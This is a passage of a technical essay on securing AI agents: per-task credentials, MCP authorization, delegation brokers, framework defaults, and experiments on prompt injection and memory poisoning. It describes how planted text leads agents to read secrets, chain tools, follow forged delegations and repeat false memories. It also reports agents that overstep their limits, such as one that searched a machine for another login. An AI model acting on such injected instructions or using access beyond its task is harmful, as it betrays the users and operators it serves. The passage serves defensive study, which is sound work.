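The browser enforces these limits, but a variant of the User Alignment Critic judges whether a new site is relevant, so a mistake can admit the wrong site. The limits also apply to whole origins, so if a shopping task requires a store's site, a hostile review and the checkout page may both be on that permitted site.

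OpenAI's Safe Url checks whether ChatGPT is about to send a third party any information it learned in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to try another way. The check covers page visits and bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in its Deep Research agent. Apps inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks the user for consent. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier, because the model refuses to cooperate.

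Safe Url restricts only the outward communication in Willison's trifecta. The agent can still read private data and untrusted pages, so it restricts users less than FIDES does. But the check depends on recognising private information in a request, and it does not prevent a false answer or an unwanted purchase that sends no private data.

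## Granting authority per task and checking it at the resource

Rules on data flow can stop an outsider from steering a payment, but they don't establish whether anyone authorised it. OpenAI's invoice agent goes wrong without any hostile text when it tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse. It has a valid login to the payment system, the vendor is approved, and the amount is within the limit. OpenAI argues that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without authorising everything it could do there. Something other than the agent therefore has to check whether the payment is part of its task.

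OpenAI compares how an employee, conventional software and an AI agent would handle a subscription renewal while processing invoices. The employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone. The software would stop because none of its rules cover renewals. The agent may pay, reasoning that the subscription helps it process invoices. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to the task and requiring separate approval for anything that creates a new commitment, so that routine invoices still go through unattended.

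The permission has to be specific to the task. A credential for "payments to approved vendors below the limit" would allow the renewal, but a credential for a single approved invoice would not.

The best place to check whether an action is allowed is the system it affects. Unlike an approval rule that matches a command's text, a payment system receives the actual payee and amount, whichever tool or script sent them, so it can refuse the request whatever the agent has read or concluded. OpenAI gives the same advice for other systems, such as code repositories, whose own protections should block unsafe changes.

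### Separate identities for the user, agent, runtime and task

If an agent logs in with an employee's account, the payment system can't distinguish the agent's payments from the employee's. OpenAI recommends keeping four identities apart:

| Identity | What it establishes | Invoice example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | On whose behalf the work is done | An accounts clerk |
| Agent | Which software is acting | The company's invoice agent |
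| Runtime | Which running copy is acting, and where | One container on a company server |
| Task | What the work is for, and its limits | Paying one approved invoice |

With separate identities, a company can let the clerk sign contracts without letting an agent sign them on the clerk's behalf. It can also cut off a compromised container without locking out the clerk or stopping other agents.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do much of this with existing standards. It builds on OAuth, a widely used standard that gives a program limited access to a user's account without giving it the user's password. An OAuth access token can identify the agent in one field and the user in another, and the paper requires the system that receives the token to consider both.

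### From a task to a short-lived credential

In the arrangement OpenAI describes, authority for the invoice would pass through these steps:

1. The clerk asks the agent to pay an approved invoice. The company's systems create a task token, which records the clerk, the runtime and what the task permits.
2. When the agent is ready to pay, its harness exchanges the task token for a short-lived credential that covers one action on one resource, in this case the payment.
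3. The payment system checks that the credential is genuine and still valid, and that it covers the payment requested.
4. When the task ends, any remaining authority expires.

The exchange in the second step lets the company refuse before the agent contacts the payment system. If the task needs more authority, OpenAI advises pausing for a new decision instead of quietly widening the old grant.

The model never needs to see the credential, because the harness can attach it to the request. Kasselman and colleagues make it a firm requirement that the model not see it, so that planted instructions can't get the model to reveal it. They also advise against static API keys, which are fixed passwords for programs. These keys usually last a long time, and anyone who copies one can use it. Short-lived credentials would also help limit overreach, because an agent that searched a machine for another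 login, as one did in Anthropic's incident log, would find fewer that still worked.

A credential can also pass through several internal services after the payment system receives it, and any of them might log it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the credential for a transaction token, which is valid for a single transaction with fixed details. Someone who found the token in a log couldn't use it to make a larger payment.

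When a user clicks "allow" in an agent's own interface, the payment system has no proof of it. Kasselman and colleagues say that such a click isn't authorization by itself. They say the authorization server should confirm the request with the user separately, for example through a phone notification, and then issue a token that the payment system can verify. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for this doesn't fit mid-task confirmations very well.

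Ending a task early requires both stopping the agent and revoking its tokens. According to OpenAI, stopping an agent may leave valid tokens with other services, and revoking a token doesn't stop work already in progress.

### What MCP checks

Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its software kits had passed 400 million downloads a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). MCP's current specification, *Authorization* (2026), dates from the same month and builds on OAuth.

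When an agent's MCP client contacts a protected server without a token, the server rejects the request and points the client to where it can get one. The server should also list the scopes, or kinds of permission, that the request needs, such as `files:read`. The client opens a browser, where the user logs in and approves access. The authorization server then issues a token, which the client sends with every request.

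The MCP server must check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for that MCP server. A token for a calendar server therefore doesn't work on a payment server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the client's token to another service. To call that service, the server must get a separate token.

If an agent with `files:read` tries to change a file, the server should refuse and ask for `files:write`. The client then requests a new token covering the new scope and all those it requested before. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that long-running tasks may need more privileges as new information comes in, and that keeping the old scopes preserves access the agent still needs. But permissions then accumulate, so by the end of a session the token may cover everything the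 agent has needed at any point, whereas per-task authority is supposed to shrink back when each task is done.

How closely a scope matches a task depends on the server. It can work out the required scopes from the details of a request, so a careful developer could make them narrow, but nothing prevents a developer from defining a single scope that covers every payment.

The specification also leaves much to whoever builds or runs the server. Authorization is optional, and the authorization rules apply only to servers reached over HTTP. A local server that communicates directly with the client takes its credentials from its environment, which may include a long-lived key. The specification recommends short token lifetimes but does not require them. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, more than 40% of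 which offered tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

### Attenuation when agents delegate

MCP's rules cover a client and a server. They don't require a coordinating agent to give a subagent less authority than the coordinator has, or require the token to record how authority passed from the person to the subagent.

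Attenuation is the rule that authority may shrink when delegated but never grow. If *A*₀ is the person's authority, *A*₁ is the first agent's and *A*₂ is the second agent's, then *A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) calculates an agent's effective authority as the intersection of all the permissions along the chain, leaving out any that have expired. Suppose a developer may read, push and merge code, and gives a coordinating agent permission to read and push. If the coordinator starts a subagent whose settings allow it to read and merge, the subagent can only read. It can't merge because the coordinator didn't have that permission to pass on.

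In the coding example with several agents, the agent that reads the stranger's issue could hold a token that only allows reading issues, and the agent that pushes the fix could hold a token that only allows pushing to a single branch. If the issue hijacked the first agent, that agent's summary might still mislead the others, but no message could give them access to another repository.

Some existing tokens support attenuation. Any holder of a macaroon, a type of token introduced in 2014, can add restrictions before passing it on, but nobody can remove them. Tallam argues that agents also need other features that ordinary authorization systems lack. These systems usually consider only the most recent caller, so they lose the chain of delegation behind it.

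### A broker that assumes the model is hijacked

Dantuluri and Sundi's standard for a well-governed system is that an agent must stay within its delegated authority even if an attacker controls everything its model writes. They consider four threats:

- **Confused deputy:** planted text gets an agent to use authority it properly holds for the attacker's purposes.
- **Token theft:** an attacker copies a credential and uses it from somewhere else.
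- **Privilege escalation:** planted text gets an agent to acquire or use permissions that its task doesn't need.
- **Compromised subagent:** an attacker takes over a subagent that has more authority than its task requires.

Dantuluri and Sundi compared three orchestration frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) with MCP. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. By default, none of the frameworks prevented any of the four threats. MCP partly prevented token theft, because a stolen token works on only one server, but it didn't prevent the other three. Dantuluri and Sundi point out that none of the frameworks claims to be an authorization system, so the results reflect a missing authorization layer rather than a defect in an existing one.

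They built a broker to supply that layer. It is about 160 lines of ordinary code that sits between agents and their tools, and it makes its decisions without a model. Each agent has a cryptographic identity. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that covers only the smaller task and works only for the agent that receives it. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token's signature, holder, limits and revocation status. Revoking a token also cancels every token derived from it.

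The broker blocked the test scenarios for all four threats, withstood 11 attacks on its own design, and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised subagent could perform an average of 1.5 of 8,100 possible actions, compared with all 8,100 when every agent shared one broad credential. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so speed is no reason to leave it out.

The result of the comparison with 8,100 actions follows from its set-up, because Dantuluri and Sundi gave the unprotected subagent a credential for everything and the protected one a token for its task. The comparison confirms that the broker enforces the grants it receives, but those grants came from a test program, not from a person trying to predict what an agent will need. Dantuluri and Sundi haven't tested the broker with a live model or inside any of the frameworks. They work for VotalAI, which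 sells a product based on the same principles, and haven't released the broker's code.

Their ratings of MCP should also be read with some caution. Two of their tables conflict on whether it supports key rotation, revocation and auditing. The ratings also give MCP full credit for short-lived tokens, which the specification only recommends.

The broker relies on two conditions outside its own code: attackers can't impersonate an agent, and every call passes through the broker. Dantuluri and Sundi confirmed in a test that a stolen token works for an attacker who can impersonate the agent it belongs to. If an agent's shell can contact the payment system directly with another credential, the broker can't check that call, so the payment system needs its own check.

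### Standards still in draft

Many of the components are well established. For example, OAuth's method for exchanging one token for another, which can record a chain of delegation, dates from 2020. The standards that would combine these components for agents are mostly unfinished, and MCP builds on OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft.

Kasselman and colleagues, who come from companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the identity provider Okta, wrote their proposal as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF develops many of the internet's technical standards. One of its working groups has since adopted the draft and replaced it with a renamed version, according to the draft's status page in September 2026. Adoption means the group will develop the text, but it does not mean the IETF has approved it as a standard.

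The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agent identity. The guidelines will be voluntary. A related draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to demonstrate how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would at first exclude agents from untrusted outside sources.

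The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which still described the project as planned in November. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, was still inviting comments to help develop a project description. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" is the page's new term for AI.)

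A NIST post based on the responses describes many of the problems as ones that have troubled identity management for decades, which supports reusing existing standards. But Booth and colleagues also asked a question specific to agents, which is how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

### Misusing authority the agent properly holds

The confused deputy is the hardest of the four threats for this approach. Dantuluri and Sundi define it as a case where "the agent is authorized; the use is not intended", yet they report that the broker blocked it. The broker checks a call against the limits in a token, so it can block only misuse that those limits exclude. If the agent may push to a branch, the broker will let it push a bad change there.

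Per-task credentials, like the tokens Hardy proposed for Tymshare's compiler, protect an agent against a stranger who names a repository outside the task, but not against one who wants the agent to misuse the repository it is supposed to be working on.

Narrower grants reduce this problem. If the credential fixes the payee, the amount and the invoice number, a hijacked invoice agent can't redirect the payment. Those details must come from a source the attacker can't influence, such as the company's record of the approved invoice. If the agent reads a hostile invoice and then requests a credential to match it, the authorization server may issue a valid credential for the wrong payment.

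Kasselman and colleagues expect someone or something to translate the agent's "mission", usually written in ordinary language, into permissions before the agent requests access, but their draft does not cover how to do this. Ji and colleagues met the same difficulty and assumed an oracle that supplies the smallest set of actions for a request. Dantuluri and Sundi describe PAuth, a system that tries to reduce the difficulty by deriving limits from the user's request. The server can then check that a value such as a payee came from a legitimate step in the task and not from planted text.

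Leaks are harder to prevent at the resource. A coding agent needs permission to read the private code it is fixing, but the repository can't control what happens to the code afterwards, and a stranger's server will accept it. OpenAI therefore considers that a policy allowing an agent to analyse customer records is incomplete unless the runtime also limits where the data can go.

Harm can also come from a sequence of permitted actions. A customer database may properly let an agent read a record, and an email service may properly let it send a message, but neither service has information about the other request. Tallam proposes a central decision point that tracks the session and can block an agent from sending anything outside after it has read confidential data. This brings back some of the restrictions of data-flow rules, and Tallam has tested only the core of the design, not a full system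 with a live agent.

Some requests also don't contain enough information for a narrow grant. In Anthropic's "cancel my job" incident, a credential for one named job would have prevented the agent's wrong guess, but someone would first have had to learn which job the user meant. A credential for all the user's jobs would have let the agent cancel the wrong one. Asking the user would settle which job to cancel, but if every unclear request needs a new grant, the user will soon be answering frequent prompts again.

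## Frameworks and self-hosted agents that leave authorization to the operator

Claude Code, Codex and Chrome's agent all come with rules about which actions need permission. Most orchestration frameworks have few such rules because they are libraries for building agents. The developer chooses the agent's tools and credentials and decides which of its actions need permission. Some self-hosted agents leave many of the same choices to whoever runs them.

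### The case for letting the developer decide

The people who write a general library can't know what each application should allow. Suppose a library includes a tool that deletes files. An agent that clears out old backups would be useless without it, but allowing an agent that summarises reports to use it would needlessly put that agent's users at risk. The application's developer knows which agent they are building, whose data it handles and which mistakes the business can tolerate. The library should therefore supply mechanisms, such as approval prompts and hooks, and let the developer decide where to use them.

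In its safety guidance for Agent Framework, the successor to its earlier multi-agent framework AutoGen, Microsoft describes security as a responsibility that the framework shares with developers, who must check inputs, secure data flows and configure tools. Agent Framework doesn't limit input length or request rate, because it "doesn't know what is reasonable for your scenario." It also runs every tool without approval unless the developer requires it. Microsoft recommends requiring approval for tools that change something, handle sensitive data, have irreversible effects or affect many things at once.

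LangChain, the company that makes the LangChain and LangGraph frameworks, tells developers in its *Security policy* to assume that an agent may use a credential in any way the credential allows. If a database password permits deletion, the developer should expect that the model may delete data. LangChain recommends combining narrow permissions with other protections, such as using a read-only password and running the agent in a container. Its Deep Agents package follows what LangChain calls a "trust the LLM" model, in which the agent can do anything its tools allow. Despite the name, the developer has to set limits in the tools or the sandbox and not expect the model to restrain itself.

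This is good advice because a read-only password protects the data even from a program that bypasses the library. Developers can also use LangGraph's interrupts to have a person approve a step.

A library's authors can't choose the right policy, but that doesn't mean a tool should run freely when the developer hasn't chosen one. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a new tool would stay blocked until the developer had decided whether it needs approval. Adding a tool is partly such a decision, as a defender of the current defaults could reply, since nobody adds a tool they don't want the agent to use. But a developer who adds an email tool hasn't yet decided who may receive the emails, or whether the agent may send one after reading a stranger's text. Microsoft itself tells developers to treat the arguments a model supplies to a tool as untrusted input, like text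 a visitor types into a website.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents a runtime that sends the agent's proposed tool calls through a permission layer, whether the tool is built in or comes from a plugin or an MCP server. As with the libraries, the application that contains the agent supplies the policy, but developers using Agentao don't have to build a separate check into every tool. The paper doesn't claim formal guarantees. Microsoft has also added a stronger option to its own framework, and a newer version of its guidance refers developers to FIDES for fixed rules on data flow.

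### A prototype that trusted its own computer

AutoGen Studio is an interface for assembling AutoGen agents with little code. In *AutoGen Studio*, Microsoft describes it as a research prototype that isn't meant for production, and tells developers to use the AutoGen framework and add their own authentication and other security features. Developers can take on that responsibility only if the framework's settings do what they appear to do.

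Microsoft's *AutoJack* (2026) describes a flaw in a development version of AutoGen Studio. If an agent on the same computer opened a malicious web page, the page could make AutoGen Studio run programs under the developer's account. AutoGen Studio treated connections from its own computer as coming from the developer, but a page opened by the agent could make such a connection too.

Turning on authentication would not have protected a developer, because the setting didn't cover the connection involved. Microsoft fixed the flaw before it reached any published package, so it affected only people who had built AutoGen Studio from source during a limited period. Microsoft now advises developers to require authentication even for local services with significant powers, and to run browsing agents under a separate account or in a container.

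Microsoft's responsible-use FAQ, *AutoGen*, suggests Docker for running code that agents write and says developers are responsible for safeguards such as human review. Microsoft now only maintains AutoGen and directs new work to Agent Framework, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. Existing AutoGen applications may therefore need those safeguards for years.

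### Whom OpenClaw trusts

OpenClaw is a complete agent that people install on their own computer or server and can contact through messaging apps. It can run shell commands, read and write files, control a browser and send messages. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, a background process called the gateway handles authentication, tracks conversations and passes each message to the right agent. The user chooses which model to connect.

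OpenClaw's security documentation assumes that everyone who operates a gateway trusts the others. In May 2026, OpenClaw described its security guidance as meant for a personal assistant with a single user. By July, it had widened this to include a team whose members trust each other. OpenClaw has never presented a shared gateway as a way to protect users from one another. Users who might attack each other need separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

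OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, as of September 2026, spells out what this means:

- Anyone who can message an agent that has tools can make use of those tools.
- Anyone who can change the gateway's configuration files counts as a trusted operator.
- Commands run on the host machine without approval by default.
- An agent outside the sandbox can by default read the conversations of every other agent on the gateway, including those with other users.

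OpenClaw has a sandbox that runs an agent's tool calls in Docker containers, but the operator has to turn it on. Its default settings stop a sandboxed agent from reading most other conversations, though agents outside the sandbox can still read the sandboxed agent's conversations. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* quotes OpenClaw's caution that the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary".

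These defaults suit one person who wants an assistant with full use of their computer. They suit a company less well, because colleagues who trust each other with ordinary work may still want to keep their conversations private from one another.

OpenClaw recommends deciding first who can talk to the agent and then where it can act. The model comes last, and OpenClaw advises operators to assume that someone may manipulate it and to limit the damage this could do. Restricting who can talk to the agent doesn't keep out the stranger in the coding example, who reaches it through an issue instead of a message. With the default settings, an agent hijacked this way could run commands on the host without approval, so the operator has to add the limits that OpenClaw recommends.

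OpenClaw doesn't treat prompt injection alone as a vulnerability. A report has to show that the attack also got past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. This is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, because an agent allowed to run any command will sometimes run a harmful one. But it also means a harmful attack may not count as a vulnerability if the operator never set a limit for it to break.

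### Twelve experiments on four frameworks

In *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (November 2026), Lazer, Gupta and colleagues tested what happens when checks are missing. They ran twelve experiments on LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, all using OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. The attacker could plant instructions, supply files, tamper with an agent's memory or impersonate another agent, but had no stolen passwords or administrator access. They counted most attacks as successful only if they had an unauthorised effect, such as opening a private file, and not if the model merely proposed a harmful command.

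| Attack | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions to read a secret file, given directly or planted in a document | Three of four wordings failed everywhere. The fourth made every agent except AutoGen's call the file-reading tool, but none revealed the secret in its answer. |
| Unauthorised chain of tool calls | Succeeded in all four |
| Change to a file link after the permission check | Succeeded in all four |
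| File path leading outside the permitted folder | Failed in all four protected configurations |
| Unauthorised shell command | Failed in all four. LangChain's agent tried to run it, but an approval step stopped it. |
| Encoded instruction passed to a component with more privileges | Succeeded in three and partly in LangChain |
| Harmful command passed from a planner to an executor | Reached the executor in all four, but a filter blocked it |
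| False claims in the current conversation | Repeated in 66.9% to 92.8% of responses |
| False records in long-term memory | Repeated in 45.1% to 49.3% of responses |
| Forged delegation from another agent | Succeeded in all four without a separate check and failed with one |
| Forged approval from a trusted reviewer | Succeeded in all four without a separate check and failed with one |

In the tool-chaining experiment, the agent's task was to summarise a report, but the attacker wanted it to read a secret, encode it and write it to a file. The agent had tools for all of these steps, though the task needed none of them. All four agents read the secret, and they varied in how much of the rest they carried out. Nothing checked the calls against the task, so an agent with permission to use each tool could combine them for any purpose.

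The two file experiments differ in when the check happened. In one, to block paths outside the permitted folder, LangChain, LangGraph and AutoGen worked out where each path led, and OpenClaw relied on its sandbox. In the other, a link led to a harmless file when the software checked it and to a private file when the agent read it, so the software relied on an outdated permission. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about reusing earlier checks applies here, and Lazer and colleagues recommend checking at the moment of access.

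### What the experiments can't settle

These results apply less widely because they come from a single model, gpt-4o-mini. It is a small model from 2024, and newer models may follow fewer planted instructions. When all four frameworks gave the same result, the shared model may have been the reason. Lazer and colleagues say they can't separate the model's contribution to prompt injection from the framework's. But the file-link result would probably hold for a better model, because the agent was only reading the file it had been asked to read.

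Lazer and colleagues also had to write part of each application themselves. To test forged delegation, they built one version that passed requests on unchecked and another that checked who had made them. The first version's failure shows what can go wrong when a developer leaves out the check, but it doesn't show that every LangGraph or AutoGen application leaves it out. A defender of these libraries could add that the developer in the tool-chaining experiment went against LangChain's advice by giving a summarising agent tools it didn't need.

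Even so, the results suggest that supplying mechanisms is not enough. The protections worked when someone configured them, but a tool was just as easy to use without them. Dantuluri and Sundi reached a similar conclusion about default settings after finding no authorization layer in the frameworks they examined.

Lazer and colleagues don't rank the frameworks, because their results describe particular configurations. Any ranking would also depend on the attack. AutoGen's agent was the only one that never called the secret-reading tool in the prompt injection tests, but it repeated false claims from the conversation more often than any other agent.

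### False information in an agent's memory

Memory poisoning means putting false information into the records an agent keeps so that it affects later answers. Lazer and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they inserted false claims into the current conversation, presented as ordinary work notes such as a recap or a handover. Then they put false records into a long-term store that the agent searched when it answered a question. They ran both tests three times and averaged the results:

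| Framework | False claims repeated from the conversation | Accuracy with a clean conversation | False claims repeated from long-term memory | Accuracy in clean long-term tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangChain | 78.0% | 87.5% | 47.6% | 28.7% |
| LangGraph | 92.6% | 90.7% | 49.3% | 33.3% |
| AutoGen | 92.8% | 90.3% | 48.3% | 31.5% |
| OpenClaw | 66.9% | 61.3% | 45.1% | 24.1% |

No agent produced the false claims when nobody had inserted them. Once inserted, the claims continued to affect answers across three consecutive questions. OpenClaw's agent repeated them least often, but it was also the least accurate when the conversation was clean, so it may simply have made less use of what it read.

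The LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw agents each had a second step in which a model reviewed the draft answer. LangChain's agent had no such step, yet it repeated fewer false claims than LangGraph's or AutoGen's. The review didn't reliably help, possibly because the reviewer had no independent source to check the claims against.

The long-term results are harder to interpret. The agents retrieved false records for 82.3% of the relevant questions but repeated their claims in fewer than half of the responses. Accuracy was poor even in the clean tests. The memory contained 72 false records and 84 genuine ones, and a real attacker would probably struggle to plant so large a share.

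No agent broke an access rule in these tests, since each had permission to read its own memory. A false memory becomes dangerous when it influences a later action that is also permitted. In the coding example, the agent might save the claim in the stranger's issue that a security test is obsolete. A week later, it could delete the test while working on a different bug, and a reviewer who looked only at that session might not find out where the idea came from. Lazer and colleagues recommend tracking where each piece of information came from, which is also the purpose of the trust labels in FIDES.

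Microsoft's guidance for Agent Framework describes a related risk with saved conversations. An attacker who can edit the saved file could change a message's role from user to system, and the model would then give that message its highest level of trust. Developers should therefore treat a conversation from an untrusted source like any other untrusted input.

### An audit of OpenClaw's source code

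An operator who configures everything correctly still depends on the runtime's code. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, examined this code in OpenClaw in June 2026. They started with 602 security advisories (public reports of flaws) that OpenClaw published between January 31 and May 15, and could recover the faulty source code for 446 of them.

Of those flaws, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. The most common type, with 77 cases, let someone bypass an authorization check. Another 31 let a file path lead outside its permitted folder, and 30 let an attacker inject commands. These are familiar software bugs, and even a model that refuses every malicious request can't prevent them. For example, a runtime might check permission only after it has carried out the action, or run an add-on's setup code before checking whether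 the add-on is allowed.

Such bugs can do more harm in OpenClaw than in many programs because every component has the same access to the computer. A developer who builds an agent with LangChain decides what privileges the finished program gets. OpenClaw arrives as a finished program, and the code that builds prompts, loads add-ons, writes to memory and checks permissions all runs with the full privileges of the user who starts it. The runtime does not isolate these components from one another, so a bug in the memory code may expose the same files and passwords as a bug in the shell tool. An operator can reduce the damage by running the whole gateway under a separate account with little access.

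Zhang and colleagues also tested whether two widely used code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, could find these flaws. They ran the scanners on 217 advisories collected after they had finished writing their own rules. With standard rules, Semgrep detected 21.7% and CodeQL 13.8%. Adding rules designed for agent runtimes raised these rates to 66.8% and 75.1%, respectively.

These figures probably overstate how well the new rules work. A scanner got credit for any warning in a file that the repair later changed, even if the warning was about something else, which favours rules that produce many warnings. On OpenClaw's current code, the scanners with the new rules produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. Zhang and colleagues inspected 25 from each, and only 3 in each sample matched the problem the rule was meant to find, a precision of 12%.

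The scanners were also weak at detecting flaws that depend on what the developer intended. When a denylist is missing an entry, the code looks correct to anyone who doesn't know what the list should contain. Library authors have the same difficulty when they choose a policy for an application they haven't seen.

Zhang and colleagues tested only OpenClaw. They expect other local agents to have similar weaknesses because their components are similar, but haven't confirmed this. The number of advisories doesn't show that OpenClaw is less secure than its competitors, since a popular open project may attract more people who look for and report flaws.

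### What splitting the work protects

If the agent that reads the stranger's issue can't push code, it can still ask another agent to do so. Lazer and colleagues tested this in three of their experiments. In one, a component that could only decode text passed an instruction to another that could create files, and the second component followed it. In another, a planner without a shell passed a harmful command to an executor that had one. The split between planner and executor didn't stop the command, but a filter that recognised this kind of command did. The filter might have missed a command that looked more ordinary.

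The forged delegation shows why a handover between agents needs an authorization check. An attacker planted a request in a project summary, with a claim that an administrator had authorized it. The first agent turned this into a structured request and passed it to a second agent that could read protected files. Without a check, the second agent read the secret and put it in its report. In the protected version, ordinary authorization checks found that the sender had no right to delegate that action, so the software removed the action from the request and withheld the file-reading tool from the second agent.

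This check can't rely on a claim of authority in the message itself, because an attacker can write one. In the forged-approval experiment, the protected version required a separate record listing the approved action, the file and the request's identifier. A coordinator compared these details with the request before anything ran. Per-task tokens can serve a similar purpose when attenuation prevents a subagent from receiving more authority than the agent that started it.

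The agents also need to be separate in practice. Two OpenClaw agents with different names and instructions may still run under the same account, and by default each can read the other's conversations when running outside the sandbox. If the agent that reads the issue also has a shell, it may be able to find the other agent's repository token on disk and push the code itself. Giving each agent its own container and credentials would prevent this but require more setup from the operator.

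Separation doesn't make the information agents pass to each other reliable. In the coding example, the agent that reads the issue has to describe the bug to the agent that fixes it. If the stranger lied about the cause, the second agent may weaken a security check as part of the supposed fix, and the agent that pushes the code may be authorized to push that change. A handover check can confirm that each agent stayed within its authority, but someone still has to review the code.

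## Whether a model can be relied on to resist injected instructions

Sandboxes, narrow credentials and checks between agents limit the damage after hostile text has misled a model. How often an operator needs them depends on how often the model is misled. If the coding agent reads the stranger's issue, ignores the planted instruction and carries on fixing the bug, no other safeguard has to stop the attack. By late 2026, the best models ignored planted instructions nearly every time on their developers' own tests. Security specialists disagree about how far an operator should rely on that resistance.

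### Training against an automated attacker

Much of the improvement comes from attacking models and training them on the results. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company did this for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI trained a language model to act as the attacker, using reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The attacker could test an injection on a simulated agent, see how the agent reasoned and acted, and revise the attack before settling on it. OpenAI then trained the real agent to ignore the attacks that worked. In one successful attack, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

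By July 2026, OpenAI had an AI attacker called GPT-Red, which trains alongside the models it attacks so that both improve. It found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI says that human testing had become a bottleneck and that its latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, meaning they scored so close to perfect that the tests could no longer expose their remaining weaknesses.

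OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to measure its models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. About 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect attacks. The stranger's issue is an indirect attack. A month later, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the testing of that model. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, so 0.21% succeeded, about one-eighteenth of the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

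Other models in the same generation don't necessarily match Astra's result. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October result for GPT-6 Sol, in which 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. An operator who reads about Astra and deploys GPT-6 Sol may therefore get much less resistance than expected.

Because OpenAI uses the GPT-Red approach both to train its models and to test them, a high score may partly reflect practice against one style of attack. Results from the security firm Gray Swan are a useful comparison. Its benchmark covers coding, tool use and computer use, and estimates how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The Claude figures below come from The Decoder, which took them from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, and the GPT figures come from the Astra card:

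| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The two companies may not have used the same attacks, so comparing models from one company is more reliable than comparing models across the two. Both companies' newer models did much better than their older ones. But 8.5% is still much higher than the 0.21% in OpenAI's own test, partly because an attacker gets 15 tries and partly because the attacks are different.

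### The case for expecting more improvement

OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would, and its account of how attacks have changed gives this some support. Early attacks could be as simple as adding an instruction to a Wikipedia article, and models often followed it. As models improved, attackers had to invent plausible business reasons for their requests. Such attacks could still succeed, as an email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 did in 50% of tests.

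Newer models also do better when nobody has told them what to distrust. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent with a browsing task could find a message board that encouraged it to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the board's instructions 52% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI kept revising this test to provoke the behaviour, so the 52% figure doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

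A public challenge produced a similar result with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. People made 6,000 attempts to get an email-reading agent to leak a secret, and all of them failed. The agent's instructions, which probably helped, told it never to reveal credentials or run commands based on an email's contents. Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder.

It is less clear that the improvement comes from intelligence. GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna are smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol, but both did slightly better on OpenAI's indirect test, with failure rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. Sol still scored highest of the three, and Luna lowest, on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of medical ability for clinicians' work. The differences in resistance are small, but they suggest that a more capable model doesn't automatically resist more attacks. Specific training against injection may matter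 more.

### Why a low failure rate doesn't satisfy the sceptics

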